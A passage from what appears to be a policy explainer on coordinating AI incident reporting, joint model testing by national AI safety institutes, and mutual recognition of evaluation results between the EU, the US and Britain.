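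Repeating a form is a minor burden for a company that spends billions on training. The greater danger is that its accounts will differ. On 4 March the company may not know how the breach began, and by 16 March it may have changed its explanation. Regulators could agree on a common first report that gives the date, the model and the known effects, and let each authority ask for more later. They would also need a shared incident number so that officials in Brussels and Albany could tell whether two reports described the same event.

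SB 53 already allows limited recognition of federal rules. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's as well. No binding federal rule exists yet for the office to designate.

### Joint testing and mutual recognition

The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, the EU and others founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 the network changed its name to refer to measurement, evaluation and science rather than safety.

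In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Its weights were public, so the institutes didn't need confidential access. They ran similar tests of general knowledge, hallucination and performance in several languages to see whether they got the same results. The exercise was useful practice, but it doesn't show that governments would share the results of a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

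The political efforts of 2026 are broader and less advanced. The EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI since the American midterm elections, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen is raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and argues that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and will probably happen again. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and several European policy groups want the EU to support it.

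Mutual recognition means that one authority accepts another's assessment instead of repeating it. European product law already lets the EU make agreements under which assessment bodies in other countries do the work of notified bodies. Such agreements could eventually help makers of high-risk systems such as the Lyon firm's. They offer little to developers of frontier models, because neither the EU's model rules nor the American state laws produce a certificate that another authority could accept.

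One authority could accept another's test results without adopting its judgement of whether the model is safe enough. If the British institute records the model version, the harness, the computing budget and the full results, the AI Office could accept that the test took place as described and decide for itself how much danger is acceptable. The two bodies would first need to run the same test on the same model and compare their scores. An open-weight model would be easiest to start with, because neither body would need a developer's permission.
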